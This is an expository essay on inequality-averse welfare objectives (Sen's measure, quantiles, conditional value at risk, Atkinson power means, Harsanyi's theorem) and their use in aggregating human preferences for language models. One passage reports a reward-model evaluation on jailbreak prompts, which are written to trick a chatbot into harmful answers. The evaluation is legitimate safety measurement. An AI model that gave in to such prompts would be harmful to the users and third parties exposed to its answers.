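Sen's measure, μ(1 − Gini), is the expected utility of the worse-off of two randomly chosen people. The lower of two utilities equals their average minus half the gap between them. Averaged over all pairs, this is μ minus half the average gap, which equals μ(1 − Gini). *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality* describes many inequality measures as a percentage loss from the mean, and the Gini coefficient is the percentage by which the expected lower utility falls short of the mean. The pairwise penalty in group recommenders works on the same principle. If some utilities are negative, the mean may be zero and the Gini coefficient undefined, but the expected lower utility still makes sense.

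In a group of ten, Sen's measure gives the worst-off person a weight of 0.19, the next 0.17, and so on down to 0.01 for the best-off. Since every weight is positive, a gain to anyone raises the score. The table compares the two repairs with the original objective, using α = 1 for both deviations.

| Option | Mean − standard deviation | Mean − lower semideviation | Mean × (1 − Gini) |
|---|---|---|---|
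| A | **5.00** | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| B | 3.00 | 4.17 | 5.00 |
| C | 4.60 | 4.69 | **5.86** |
| D | 4.00 | **5.03** | 5.05 |
| E | 4.00 | 4.73 | 5.25 |

D scores slightly higher than A under both repairs, and with the semideviation it has the highest score of the five options. C scores highest on Sen's measure, because a random pair of people includes its one very badly-off member less than a fifth of the time. That measure also doesn't distinguish C from its mirror image, since reversing a distribution leaves the gaps between people unchanged. The semideviation gives C a score of 4.69 and its mirror image 5.83, so a planner concerned mainly with people who have fallen behind has a reason to prefer the semideviation.

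Sen's measure matches the position that Temkin defends. Moving from D to A reduces the Gini coefficient from 0.08 to 0, so it is an improvement in one respect, but the overall score falls from 5.05 to 5.

Both repaired objectives are concave in φ, so they are still easy to maximise over a convex set. But the planner can no longer compute them from M₁ and M₂, or from any finite number of moments. Four people with utilities 0, 2, 2, 2 have the same mean and standard deviation as four with 1, 1, 1, 3, but the mean minus the semideviation is 0.75 for the first group and 1.07 for the second. Sen's measure is 4.50 for eight people with utilities 4, 4, 4, 4, 6, 6, 6, 6 and 4.56 for eight with 3, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 5, 7, although both groups have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.

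## Protecting the worst-off percentile

The dispersion-adjusted mean and its repaired versions combine everyone's utility into one score. A quantile objective uses only the utility of the person a share q of the way up from the worst-off. In a group of ten with q = 0.2, this is the second worst-off person, who may be someone different under each option.

As q approaches 0, the objective becomes the worst-off rule, also called maximin because it maximises the minimum. At q = 0.5, it compares medians. In the ten-person table, C ranks first when q is above 0.1 and at most 0.5, and B ranks first for any higher q. When q is above 0.5, the choice depends on somebody in the better-off half, so the egalitarian versions lie between maximin and the median.

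The economist Charles Manski proposed quantile maximisation in 1988 as a rule for individuals facing uncertainty. He called one gamble riskier than another if its quantiles are lower up to some cutoff and higher beyond it. C is more unequal than A in this sense, with the cutoff at 0.1. The usual definition requires equal means, so it could not compare A and C.

### Order without amounts

A quantile depends on the order of people's utilities, not the gaps between them. If we replace every utility in the table with its logarithm, the highest average moves from B to E, but C still has the highest 20th percentile. C would keep the highest 20th percentile under any order-preserving rescaling applied to everyone. The planner still has to know which of two people is worse off, but not by how much.

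Around 1980, the economists Louis Gevers and Kevin Roberts showed that the converse also roughly holds. Suppose a planner can tell who is worse off but not by how much. Suppose also that her rule treats everybody alike, favours any option that is better for everyone, and compares two options only by the utilities they give. Then, for some fixed rank, the rule must choose an option whenever the person at that rank does better under it. Roberts called such a rule a positional dictatorship, and Manski and Mullahy regard the quantile objective as essentially the same thing.

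This is because trading one rank against another requires knowing the size of the differences in welfare. Moving from A to E takes 1 from each of the five worst-off people and gives 4 to each of the others. A rescaling that preserves order can make the loss much larger than the gain, or much smaller. A rule that has to give the same answer under every such rescaling therefore can't weigh the loss against the gain.

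Decision theorists have also derived quantiles from axioms. *Spectral Aggregation of Quantile Preferences* (2026) credits Chambers (2009) with axioms for quantiles as summaries of a distribution and Rostek (2010) with axioms for individuals who choose by quantiles. The paper considers a society whose members would each choose a different q, and warns that combining their preferences can also lead to a dictatorship.

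Ignoring gaps helps when the data on extreme utilities are poor. The surveys that British health authorities use to value states of health let people rate a state as worse than death, but only moderately worse. The mean depends on how far below this floor the true values lie, which analysts have commonly estimated by assuming a normal distribution. The 20th percentile is unaffected as long as fewer than a fifth of the answers are at the floor. Manski and Mullahy, who propose using quantiles here, know of no earlier applied work on positional dictatorship. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) adds that a distribution with very long tails may have no mean, though it always has quantiles.

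A gain to one person never lowers a quantile, so this objective avoids the worst fault of the dispersion-adjusted mean. But most gains don't raise it either. A and D have the same 20th percentile, although D gives one person 5 more and nobody less. Manski breaks such ties by listing several quantiles in order of priority and comparing the next one on the list. A planner who looks first at q = 0.2 and then at q = 1 chooses D over A.

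### The people below the threshold

C has the highest 20th percentile even though it leaves one person at 1, which is less than anyone gets under the other options. Lowering that person to −1,000 would not change the choice. In a country of ten million people, the 20th percentile is the utility of the two-millionth person from the bottom. A planner could make the 1,999,999 people below that person much worse off to raise that person's utility slightly.

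One way to count these people is to maximise the average utility of the worst-off share q. In finance, this average is called conditional value at risk. At q = 0.2 it covers the two worst-off people, who have 1 and 7 under C. Their average of 4 puts C behind A and D, which both average 5. C becomes the best option at q = 0.3, and B does at q = 0.85. At q = 1 the average covers everybody, so the objective is the mean.

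The worst-share average is also easier to maximise. Suppose option X gives the first of ten people 0 and the others 10, while option Y gives the second person 0 and the others 10. Both have a 20th percentile of 10. A half-and-half blend gives the first two people 5 each, which lowers the 20th percentile to 5, whereas the worst-share average is 5 for X, Y and the blend. The quantile is therefore not concave in φ, so a local maximum need not be the best option.

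In general, the worst-share average equals the highest value, over all levels v, of

v − (average shortfall below v)/q.

For C at q = 0.2, the best v is 7. Only one person is below it, by 6, so the average shortfall is 0.6 and the result is 7 − 0.6/0.2 = 4. When two options and their levels v are blended, the average shortfall is at most the weighted average of the original two, so the worst-share average is concave.

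The drawback is that the size of the gaps between values matters again. At q = 0.4, the average is 5.5 for C and 5 for A. Taking logarithms first gives averages of 1.46 for C and 1.61 for A, which reverses the order.

### When a few outweigh many

A common objection to maximin is that one person's trivial loss can block an enormous gain for everyone else. Suppose a million people have 5 each, and a new policy would give one of them 4.99 and the rest 100. A planner using maximin rejects the policy. A planner maximizing the 20th percentile accepts it, but would reject a policy that gave a fifth of the people 4.99 and the rest 100. Raising the percentile q enlarges both the group needed to block a gain and the group that the planner can neglect. The worst-share average counts everyone in that group, but at q = 0.2 it also leads the planner to reject the second policy.

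Rawls considered this objection in *A Theory of Justice*. He agreed that it seems strange for the justice of a huge gain for the better-off to depend on whether the worst-off gain or lose very little, but replied that the difference principle is not meant for such cases. It applies to the basic institutions of a society, and he expected that under just institutions the prospects of different classes would be linked closely enough to rule out such extreme disproportions. He also thought it asked too much of people to accept lower lifelong prospects for the sake of others who were already better off.

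Neither reply helps much with a single choice of treatment or chatbot answer. One patient's benefit from a drug needn't be linked to another's, so a health service can face the lopsided choices that Rawls set aside. A single funding decision also rarely settles anyone's lifetime prospects, because someone who loses from it may gain from the next.

Rawls, too, meant a group rather than the single worst-off individual. He suggested defining the least advantaged by a social position, such as unskilled worker, or by an income below half the median, and then averaging over the group to some extent. This is closer to the worst-share average than to a quantile.

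### What two moments guarantee

No finite number of moments determines a quantile, but the mean and the standard deviation limit how low it can be. Let a be the average utility of the worst-off share q, and b the average of everyone else. The overall mean is μ, so b must be q(μ − a)/(1 − q) above it. Even if there are no differences within the two groups, the variance between them is

q(μ − a)² + (1 − q)(b − μ)² = (μ − a)²·q/(1 − q).

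The total variance σ² is at least this large. Solving for a gives

a ≥ μ − σ√((1 − q)/q).

Nobody in the worst-off share has more than the q-quantile, so the q-quantile is at least a. The same bound therefore holds for the quantile, where it follows from Cantelli's inequality, a standard result in probability. The table gives the multiplier of σ and the much smaller multiplier that applies if utilities are known to be normally distributed.

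| Percentile | Multiplier for any distribution | Multiplier for a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 20th | 2 | 0.84 |
| 10th | 3 | 1.28 |
| 5th | 4.36 | 1.64 |
| 1st | 9.95 | 2.33 |

The general bound is exact when everyone in the worst-off share has the same utility and everyone else has the same higher utility. Option C meets this condition at the 10th percentile, where the bound is 6.4 − 3 × 1.8 = 1, the utility of its worst-off person.

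The dispersion-adjusted mean with α = √((1 − q)/q) is therefore the lowest q-quantile, and also the lowest worst-share average, that an option with a given mean and standard deviation could have. A planner who has decided which percentile to protect can read α off the table instead of choosing it by intuition. Conversely, a given α protects the quantile at q = 1/(1 + α²). The value α = 1, which seemed severe in the earlier examples, protects only the median, and α = 0.5 protects only the 80th percentile.

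| Option | 20th percentile | Average of worst-off fifth | Mean − 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | **5** | **5.0** |
| B | 3 | 3 | −1.0 |
| C | **7** | 4 | 2.8 |
| D | 5 | **5** | 2.5 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 1.5 |

Protecting the 20th percentile in this way has two drawbacks. It scores A well above C in the last column, even though C's actual 20th percentile is higher, and it penalizes free gains more harshly. At α = 2, the health service in the earlier example would refuse a free treatment that helped fewer than four-fifths of its patients. The treatment could not lower the actual 20th percentile, but a planner who sees only the mean and the standard deviation cannot rule out that it left some patients worse off.

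### What more moments buy

Knowing more moments narrows the range of possible utility distributions. Ge and colleagues give guarantees for the dispersion-adjusted mean and for Nash welfare but prove no theorem about quantiles. A bound for quantiles still follows, because the Wasserstein distance between two utility distributions that share k moments shrinks in proportion to 1/k.

Let w be the distance between the true distribution and an estimate. On a graph of the share of people at or below each level of utility, w is the area between the two curves. Suppose that the true q-quantile is v and the estimated one is higher by δ. Between v and v + δ, the estimated curve is still below q, while the true curve has already reached q and keeps rising. If the true density is at least c throughout this stretch, the true curve rises at a slope of at least c, and the area between the curves is at least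 that of a triangle with base δ and height cδ. This area, cδ²/2, can't exceed w, so

δ ≤ √(2w/c).

The same argument works when the estimate is too low. The density has to be at least c within √(2w/c) of the true quantile on both sides.

For the worst-share average, the bound is w/q, without any assumption about the density. Turning one distribution into the other requires moves that average w over the whole population, so even if all of these moves affected the worst-off share q, its average could change by at most w/q.

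The density condition matters because a quantile can jump. If exactly a fifth of a population has 0 and everyone else has 10, the 20th percentile is 0. Raising one person in a million from 0 to 10 moves the distribution a distance of only 0.00001 but raises the 20th percentile to 10. The average of the worst-off fifth rises by 0.00005, which is exactly w/q.

Suppose instead that utilities are spread uniformly between −1 and 1, so the density is ½, and that w = 0.01. The 20th percentile can then be wrong by up to 0.2 and the worst-share average by up to 0.05. To halve these errors, w must shrink by a factor of four for the percentile but only two for the average. Even w = 0.01 is hard to guarantee from moments alone, because some distributions on this interval share 198 moments and are still slightly more than 0.01 apart.

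### Low percentiles and worst-off groups in language models

AI researchers have usually obtained percentiles by assuming a shape for the distribution and fitting it to comparisons. In an early example, *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) trained reward models that output a range of possible utilities for each response instead of a single score. One version used a normal distribution and the other assigned probabilities to ten levels. Half of the training comparisons indicated which response was more helpful and half indicated which was less harmful, but the reward models were not given the standard used for each comparison. GPT-3.5 relabeled half of the data by the opposite standard so that the prompt would not reveal which standard applied.

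They then tested the reward models on 187 pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one.

| Reward model and score | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal distribution, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal distribution, 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
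| Ten levels, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten levels, 1st percentile | **13.4%** | 66.2% |

Scoring by the 1st percentile reduced the errors considerably, with little or no loss of accuracy on helpfulness. A standard reward model trained only on the harmlessness data had an even lower error rate, 3.7%, but its accuracy on helpfulness was no better than chance. When scores are modelled as a normal distribution, the 1st percentile is a dispersion-adjusted mean with α = 2.33. However, the spread in this experiment was between two standards of judgment, so the result is better evidence about responses that are both helpful and harmful than about unequal benefits to different people.

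*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examines how far comparisons determine the parameters of such a normal model. Adding the same number to every mean, or multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number, leaves the predicted answers unchanged. Neither change affects which response has the highest 20th percentile. Comparisons are less informative when all responses have the same mean, because the model then predicts an even split for every pair, whatever the standard deviations are.

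Fang and colleagues add two labels to each response, which record whether its utility exceeds a low threshold and a high one. If 84% of people put a response above 0 and 16% put it above 2, a normal distribution that fits those shares has a mean and standard deviation of about 1, so its 20th percentile is about 0.16. In their experiments, the labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, which may not reflect how utilities vary in a real population.

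*DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that chooses among a language model's candidate responses with a concave objective that penalises disagreement. When people rated responses to a set of test prompts, the best version of the method had an average rating of 8.08, compared with 7.56 for choosing the response with the highest estimated mean. It also lowered the standard deviation across raters from 0.67 to 0.55. On the fifth of prompts with the most disagreement, it won 51 comparisons out of 100, tied 45 and lost 4. If the estimated means had been accurate, no other way of choosing among the same candidates could have had a higher average rating, so part of the gain probably came from avoiding responses that the scoring model had overrated. The paper also reports that conditional value at risk, measured here as the average over the worst tenth of prompts rather than of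 people, improved from 6.73 to 7.62.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies maximin to groups of annotators. It sorts annotators into groups by their comparisons and trains a reward model for each group. At every training step, it finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the language model to increase that group's reward. In the main experiment, GPT-4 simulated two groups of annotators with different tastes. As the ratio of the groups went from 1:1 to 10:1, the accuracy of a single reward model for both groups fell from 70% to 42% on the minority's preferences.

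GPT-4 then judged the trained language models against the original one on 50 prompts. In one of the three pairs of groups, the maximin model won 57.5% of the time by the majority's standards and 60% by the minority's. A model trained on the single reward at 10:1 won 55% by the majority's standards and 45% by the minority's. The majority lost nothing from maximin here, although this may not hold for real groups whose preferences conflict more sharply.

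A small minority also provides little data. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) tries to reduce the resulting errors in max-min training by learning traits that the groups' preferences share. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) compares the minimum, average and maximum of the groups' rewards with an adaptive weighting that shifts towards groups the model has served badly so far. The adaptive weighting did better for the worst-off group than the average did, and scored about 0.99 out of 1 on a fairness index. The index is not very sensitive, since a standard deviation of 10% of the mean still gives a score of 0.99.

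Maximin over groups can still fail to protect the worst-off individual. If we split the ten people in the table into two groups of five, the worse-off group under C averages 5.8, because four people with 7 offset the one with 1. Both groups average 5 under A, so this version of maximin ranks C above A, whereas individual maximin would not.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) looks for a small set of reward functions that together reproduce how people split on each comparison. It doesn't require predefined groups. A planner could treat these functions as a miniature population and compute a percentile from them, but with so few functions the percentile would be coarse. With five equally weighted functions, for instance, the 20th percentile is the lowest score.

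## Maximising the average of a concave function of utility

A quantile ignores most gains, and the dispersion-adjusted mean can count a gain as a loss. Averaging an increasing concave function f of utility does neither. If one of n people gains a small amount t, only that person's term in the average changes, and the score rises by

t·f′(u)/n,

where u is the person's utility and f′(u) is the slope of f at that level. The slope is positive, so no gain lowers the score and levelling down never raises it. The slope also shrinks as u rises, so the same gain adds more to the score when it goes to someone worse off. Since utility is linear in φ, the score is concave in φ, and a planner can maximise it over a convex set as easily as the dispersion-adjusted mean.

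### The Atkinson family

Economists usually choose f from a family that Anthony Atkinson used in 1970 to measure the inequality of incomes:

f(u) = u^(1−η)/(1−η), or ln u when η = 1.

The parameter η ≥ 0 is the planner's inequality aversion. Setting η = 0 gives the mean, η = 0.5 the average square root and η = 1 Nash welfare. Utilities must be positive.

The average of f is in awkward units, so Atkinson converted it into the "equally distributed equivalent", the level that would give the same average of f if everybody had it. For this family it is

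((u₁^(1−η) + … + uₙ^(1−η))/n)^(1/(1−η)),

and for the logarithm it is the geometric mean. The Atkinson index of inequality is the percentage by which the equivalent falls short of the mean. The table gives the equivalents for the ten-person example.

| Option | η = 0 | η = 0.5 | η = 1 | η = 2 | η = 5 | Limit as η grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | **5** |
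| B | **7.00** | **6.37** | 5.74 | 4.71 | 3.56 | 3 |
| C | 6.40 | 6.16 | 5.76 | 4.38 | 1.78 | 1 |
| D | 5.50 | 5.42 | 5.36 | 5.26 | **5.12** | **5** |
| E | 6.50 | 6.25 | **6.00** | **5.54** | 4.71 | 4 |

B ranks first when η is below about 0.66, E when η is between about 0.66 and 2.9, and D at higher values. D always ranks above A because it differs from A only by a gain.

The slope of f at u is u^(−η), so a small gain in utility counts 2^η times as much for someone with half the utility. At η = 1, a planner would take a small amount of utility from a person with 10 if more than half of it reached a person with 5. At η = 2, more than a quarter would be enough.

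As η grows, the equivalent approaches the lowest utility in the group, so maximin is the limit of the family. For η above 1, the worst-off person has the largest term in the average of u^(1−η), so in a group of n people the average is between 1/n of that term and the whole term. The equivalent is therefore between the lowest utility and n^(1/(η−1)) times the lowest utility. For ten people and η = 5 this factor is 1.78, and C's equivalent is almost exactly 1.78 times its lowest utility. For ten million people the factor is about 56, so even η = 5 gives a single badly-off person little protection in a large population.

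Computer scientists often call these equivalents power means and write the exponent as p = 1 − η. According to *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits* (2026), p must be at most 1 for moving resources from better-off to worse-off people to raise welfare. Above 1, the function is convex, and as p increases the power mean approaches the utility of the best-off person. *Optimal Voting* (2026) looks for voting rules that maximise power means, and includes this limit as a case that largely represents unfairness.

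*Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) notes that six desirable axioms lead to this family. Two conditions explain its form. The first is that people unaffected by a choice should make no difference to it, which requires the planner to add up separate functions of each person's utility. The second is that multiplying everyone's utility by the same number should not change the ranking, which requires those functions to be powers or logarithms. The dispersion-adjusted mean meets the second condition but not the first, because unaffected people help to determine the mean from which it measures everyone's deviation.

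### When every concave function agrees

Planners who disagree about f can still agree on how to rank some pairs of options. One distribution of utility dominates another to second order if, for every q, the worst-off share q of the population has at least as high an average utility in the first as in the second. This holds exactly when the average of f(utility) is at least as high in the first distribution for every increasing concave f.

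For any level v, the negative of a person's shortfall below v is a concave, weakly increasing function of utility. If the average of every such function is at least as high under X as under Y, then the average shortfall below every v is no larger under X. The worst-share average is the maximum over v of v − (average shortfall below v)/q, so it is at least as high under X for every q. The converse also holds, because any increasing concave f on a bounded range can be built by adding a constant to positive multiples of these negative shortfall functions.

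In the ten-person table, D dominates A, and there is no dominance between any other pair of options. At α = 1, the dispersion-adjusted mean ranks A above D, so no increasing concave f can reproduce that ranking.

When two distributions have the same mean, dominance is equivalent to comparing their Lorenz curves, which show what share of the total goes to the worst-off 10%, 20% and so on of the population. Aaberge (2017), a tribute to Atkinson, credits him with this link between welfare and inequality, and notes that Serge-Christophe Kolm had independently published similar ideas in 1969.

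### Harsanyi's case for the mean

The best-known argument against a concave f is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. It concerns lotteries, which lead to different outcomes with known probabilities. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states its premises for a fixed population:

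- The ranking of lotteries by how good they are overall obeys the axioms of expected utility theory.
- Each person's ranking, by how good the lotteries are for that person, obeys them too.
- If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. (This is the ex ante Pareto principle, which applies before anybody knows the outcome.)

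It follows that a sum of individual utilities, on suitably chosen scales, represents the overall ranking. These are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, meaning that each person's expected utility ranks lotteries in the same order as that person does. Harsanyi called the theorem's assumptions "almost trivial" (quoted in Mongin 1994). His conclusion also supports much work on language models. *The Sign Estimator* (2025), for example, justifies adding up users' utilities by appealing to widely accepted axioms.

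This example shows how the premises rule out a concave f. One of two patients can have a utility of 9 while the other has 1, and a coin toss could decide which. Alternatively, both can have 4. The table shows the scores that a utilitarian planner and two planners who use the logarithm give these options, converted back into units of utility.

| Objective | Patient 1 gets 9, patient 2 gets 1 | A coin toss decides who gets 9 | Both get 4 |
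|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Logarithm of the utilities after the toss | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Logarithm of each patient's expected utility | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Before the toss, each patient has an expected utility of 5, so the toss is better for both than a certain utility of 4. A planner who takes logarithms of the utilities after the toss chooses 4 for both, which violates the Pareto principle. A planner who takes logarithms of expected utilities respects that principle, but she ranks the toss above both of its possible outcomes, even though she considers those outcomes equally good. This violates expected utility theory.

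Peter Diamond (1967) defended this preference for the toss because it gives the second patient a fair chance, which awarding the 9 to the first does not. Amartya Sen also doubted that a principle of rational choice for individuals has to apply to society. Harsanyi replied in the 1970s that social decisions should not be exempt from it. Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, weakened the disputed premise to allow a concern for fair chances, and derived a quadratic function of individual utilities instead of a sum.

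The planner who takes logarithms after the toss can reject the Pareto principle instead. However the coin lands, one patient will have 9 and the other 1, and she already knows she will then wish she had chosen 4 for both. It seems odd to choose the toss only because she doesn't yet know which patient will lose. Greaves cites a similar argument by Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve. She also cites an objection to the principle by Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont, who think that people's tastes deserve deference but not their factual beliefs. Everyone might favour a lottery only because each person is mistaken about the odds.

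*When to Ask a Question* (2026), a study of when an AI tool should ask its user for more information, applies the Atkinson family to realised outcomes, as this second planner does. This approach has an awkward consequence when only one person is involved. Suppose a patient can have either a utility of 4 for certain or a coin toss between 1 and 9. The toss gives her higher expected utility, yet the planner chooses 4 for her, although nobody else has a competing claim. Michael Otsuka and Voorhoeve based an objection on such cases. Derek Parfit replied to them in *Another defence of the priority view* (2012) and discussed whether acts that can affect only one person differ morally from acts that can affect several.

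If every option has a certain outcome, a planner can use any f without violating Harsanyi's premises. But the effects of medical treatments are rarely certain, so a health service would have to decide which premise to give up.

### Counting diminishing returns twice

Even if all the premises hold, Harsanyi's sum is utilitarian only if von Neumann–Morgenstern utility measures well-being. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that he first derived an additive function and then claimed it was utilitarian. Sen and John Weymark objected to the second step. Suppose people are cautious about their own well-being, so that everyone's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility is the square root of their well-being. Harsanyi's sum is then a sum of square roots, which is a concave objective. The sum is 4.47 for two people who each have a well-being of 5, but 4 for two people with 1 and 9, although total well-being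 is 10 in both cases.

Critics also complain that concave objectives count diminishing returns twice. Suppose utility is the square root of income, and two people have incomes of 16 and 64, so their utilities are 4 and 8. A little extra income raises the poorer person's utility twice as much as the richer person's, so a planner who maximises mean utility already favours the poorer person by two to one. If she averages the logarithm of utility instead, the ratio becomes four to one. If she chose the logarithm because money matters less to the rich, she has adjusted for that twice, since the utilities already reflect it.

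The two uses of concavity are easy to confuse because Atkinson worked with incomes. Sattinger (2019) contrasts Atkinson's measure with an older one by Hugh Dalton, which compares average utility with the utility of the average income. Atkinson's measure does not refer to a specific utility function, so its concave function of income can reflect how quickly the benefit of extra money falls as income rises, how much priority the worse-off should have, or both.

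Parfit answers the charge by saying that the second adjustment is deliberate. In *On giving priority to the worse off* (1991), he bases the priority view, now usually called prioritarianism, on the diminishing moral importance of utility rather than the diminishing utility of resources. In the income example, the money helps the poorer person twice as much, and each unit of help also matters twice as much. A utilitarian favours badly-off people when they are easier to help, but a prioritarian may favour them even when they are harder to help.

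This priority does not depend on how well off other people are. Parfit compares the worse-off to people at high altitudes, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived lower down. This fits the condition that unaffected people should make no difference. But the priority view doesn't specify how much priority the worse-off should get, so the planner still has to choose η by judgment, just as she had to choose α.

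Greaves raises the deeper problem that the two adjustments can be impossible to tell apart. The logarithm of the square root of income is half the logarithm of income, so a prioritarian with η = 1 who thinks utility is the square root of income ranks every income distribution exactly as a utilitarian who thinks utility is the logarithm of income. They really disagree only if something other than their rankings fixes the scale of utility. Greaves argues that before decision theory the word "well-being" did not pick out one scale. On her view, Harsanyi was free to adopt the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, and his dispute with Sen and Weymark is about words. Prioritarians would then have to say what fixes their own scale before "a concave function of well-being" has a definite meaning.

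In the linear model, the scale comes from the assumption that utility is linear in the features. If one feature is hours of pain relief, and the tenth hour helps less than the first, then part of the curvature of a concave f corrects an error in the model, and only the rest represents priority for the worse-off.

### Why two moments can mislead

A planner who knows only M₁ and M₂ might approximate the logarithm by a quadratic. Close to the mean,

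ln u ≈ ln μ + (u − μ)/μ − (u − μ)²/(2μ²).

Averaged over people, the middle term vanishes and the last becomes a variance, which leaves

ln μ − σ²/(2μ²).

For C and E, the quadratic approximation gives geometric means of about 6.15 and 6.04, so the planner chooses C. The true values are 5.76 and 6.00, so she should have chosen E. The approximation fails for the person in C with a utility of 1, which is far below C's mean of 6.4. It counts that person's utility as if it were 1.93.

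No other formula that uses only the mean and standard deviation would solve the problem. C and its mirror image from earlier have the same mean and standard deviation, so any such formula must give them the same score. But the mirror image has a geometric mean of 6.23, and the correct ranking puts E between the two.

By the same expansion, the equally distributed equivalent for any η is about μ − ησ²/(2μ). When σ is small compared with μ, the penalty is tiny and the approximation is usually good. For example, if the standard deviation is 5% of the mean, the equivalent is less than 1% below the mean even when η = 6.

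Adding higher-moment terms to this expansion can make the estimate worse, because the series doesn't converge if anyone's utility is more than twice the mean.

### A polynomial that works over the whole range

Ge and colleagues instead use a polynomial that stays close to the logarithm over a whole interval. The planner has to know in advance that every utility lies between some a > 0 and b. Let r = b/a. (The published theorem defines r as a/b, but its proof requires b/a.)

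The method first rescales utility to a variable t that runs from −1 to 1, by writing u = (a + b)/2 + t(b − a)/2. It then uses the Chebyshev polynomials, T₁ = t, T₂ = 2t² − 1, T₃ = 4t³ − 3t and so on, which satisfy Tⱼ(cos x) = cos(jx). Since a cosine is never larger than 1 in size, neither is Tⱼ(t) anywhere on the interval. With s = (√r − 1)/(√r + 1), the logarithm is exactly

ln u = c + 2(s·T₁(t) − s²·T₂(t)/2 + s³·T₃(t)/3 − …),

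where c is a constant that depends only on a and b. Stopping after k terms leaves a polynomial of degree k, and the planner can compute its average from the first k moments. The omitted terms are at most 2sʲ/j each, for j = k + 1 and above. Adding them up as a geometric series bounds the error by

((√r − 1)/(k + 1)) · (1 − 2/(√r + 1))^k,

since s = 1 − 2/(√r + 1). The polynomial is this close to the logarithm for every utility in the interval, so the average is too.

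If the highest possible utility is four times the lowest, then r = 4 and s = 1/3. The error is at most 0.037 with two moments and 0.0025 with four, which correspond to about 3.7% and 0.25% of the geometric mean. If r = 100, the error is at most 0.11 with ten moments and 0.008 with twenty.

The utilities in the ten-person example run from 1 to 11. On that interval, the method gives these geometric means for C and E:

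| Moments used | C | E | Bound on the error in the average logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | **6.26** | 5.96 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 5.88 | **5.96** | 0.09 |
| 4 | 5.70 | **6.07** | 0.04 |
| 5 | 5.77 | **6.02** | 0.02 |
| Exact value | 5.76 | **6.00** | – |

Three moments are enough to rank E above C, but the bound guarantees the right choice only with five or more, when twice the error is less than the true difference of 0.04 between the average logarithms.

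The planner needs more moments when utilities can be close to zero, because the logarithm falls without limit there while a polynomial stays finite. Lowering a raises r and brings s closer to 1, so the error shrinks more slowly with each extra moment. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, the planner needs 3 moments when r = 4, 19 when r = 100 and 196 when r = 10,000. With only three features, the first 196 moments contain about 1.3 million distinct numbers.

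A less sharply curved function makes this easier. The square root is finite at zero, and the best polynomial of degree k stays within about 0.14/k of it everywhere from 0 to 1. The choice of function also matters ethically, since one person at zero makes the geometric mean zero however well everyone else does. *GTAlign* (2025) treats this as an advantage. It trains an AI assistant to maximise the geometric mean of the user's welfare and the model's, so that the score is zero if either is zero.

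### Concave objectives in AI systems

Bakker and colleagues at DeepMind built an early system that let its designers vary η. Groups of British participants wrote short opinions on political questions, and a language model drafted 16 statements that the group might agree on. A reward model predicted how strongly each person would agree with each statement, and the system selected the one that scored highest on a welfare function from the Atkinson family. In the main experiments, which used the mean, people preferred the system's statements to the best human-written opinions more than 65% of the time.

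The researchers then compared selecting statements by the mean, by Nash welfare and by the minimum. When people rated the statements, no set did best by the standard used to select it. The only difference clearly larger than chance was that statements selected for their mean had a higher minimum than those selected for their minimum. Bakker and colleagues suggest that selecting by the mean already raised the lowest ratings, leaving little room for the egalitarian rules to improve them. Prediction errors may also have contributed, since the lowest of several noisy predictions is often low because of the noise.

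In *Who Should We Listen to More?*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) apply a concave function to how accurately the training data represent each person. An AI model labels most comparisons on behalf of simulated people, and the system can replace a fifth of the labels with correct ones. It repeatedly picks the comparison whose correction would raise estimated welfare most. The paper proves that this step-by-step rule finds the selection that maximises the estimated objective.

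Raising η from 0 to 6, with everyone weighted equally, improved accuracy for the worst-represented tenth of people by only 0.08 to 0.29 percentage points. When the system also gave double weight to a designated tenth of the people, curvature raised accuracy for the worst-represented tenth by 1.16 to 1.54 points but lowered it somewhat for the designated group. After training on the labels, however, four combinations of curvature and group weight differed by at most 0.13 points on any measure, while choosing comparisons by this method instead of at random made a difference of at least 0.37 points.

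The small effect of η is less surprising given how close the utilities were. Before any corrections, the average in one collection was 0.82 and the average for the worst-represented tenth was 0.77. The researchers also added 0.5 to every utility before applying f, which brought the ratio between the two even closer to 1. With η = 6, a person at the lower level had only about 25% more weight than a person at the average. A high η therefore does not necessarily make an objective strongly egalitarian in practice.

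*From Efficiency to Equity* (Gowaikar, Berard et al., 2025) uses the Atkinson index to measure how unequally a model's errors fall on different users. Its data include 19,990 comparisons of Montreal street views by 22 people. The index is most sensitive to low values, which here are the errors of the best-served users. Suppose nine users have an error rate of 10% and one has 40%. With η = 1, the index is 0.12. If nine have 20% and one has 1%, it rises to 0.18, although the outlier is now the best-served user. Applying the index to accuracy instead of error would make it most sensitive to the worst-served users.

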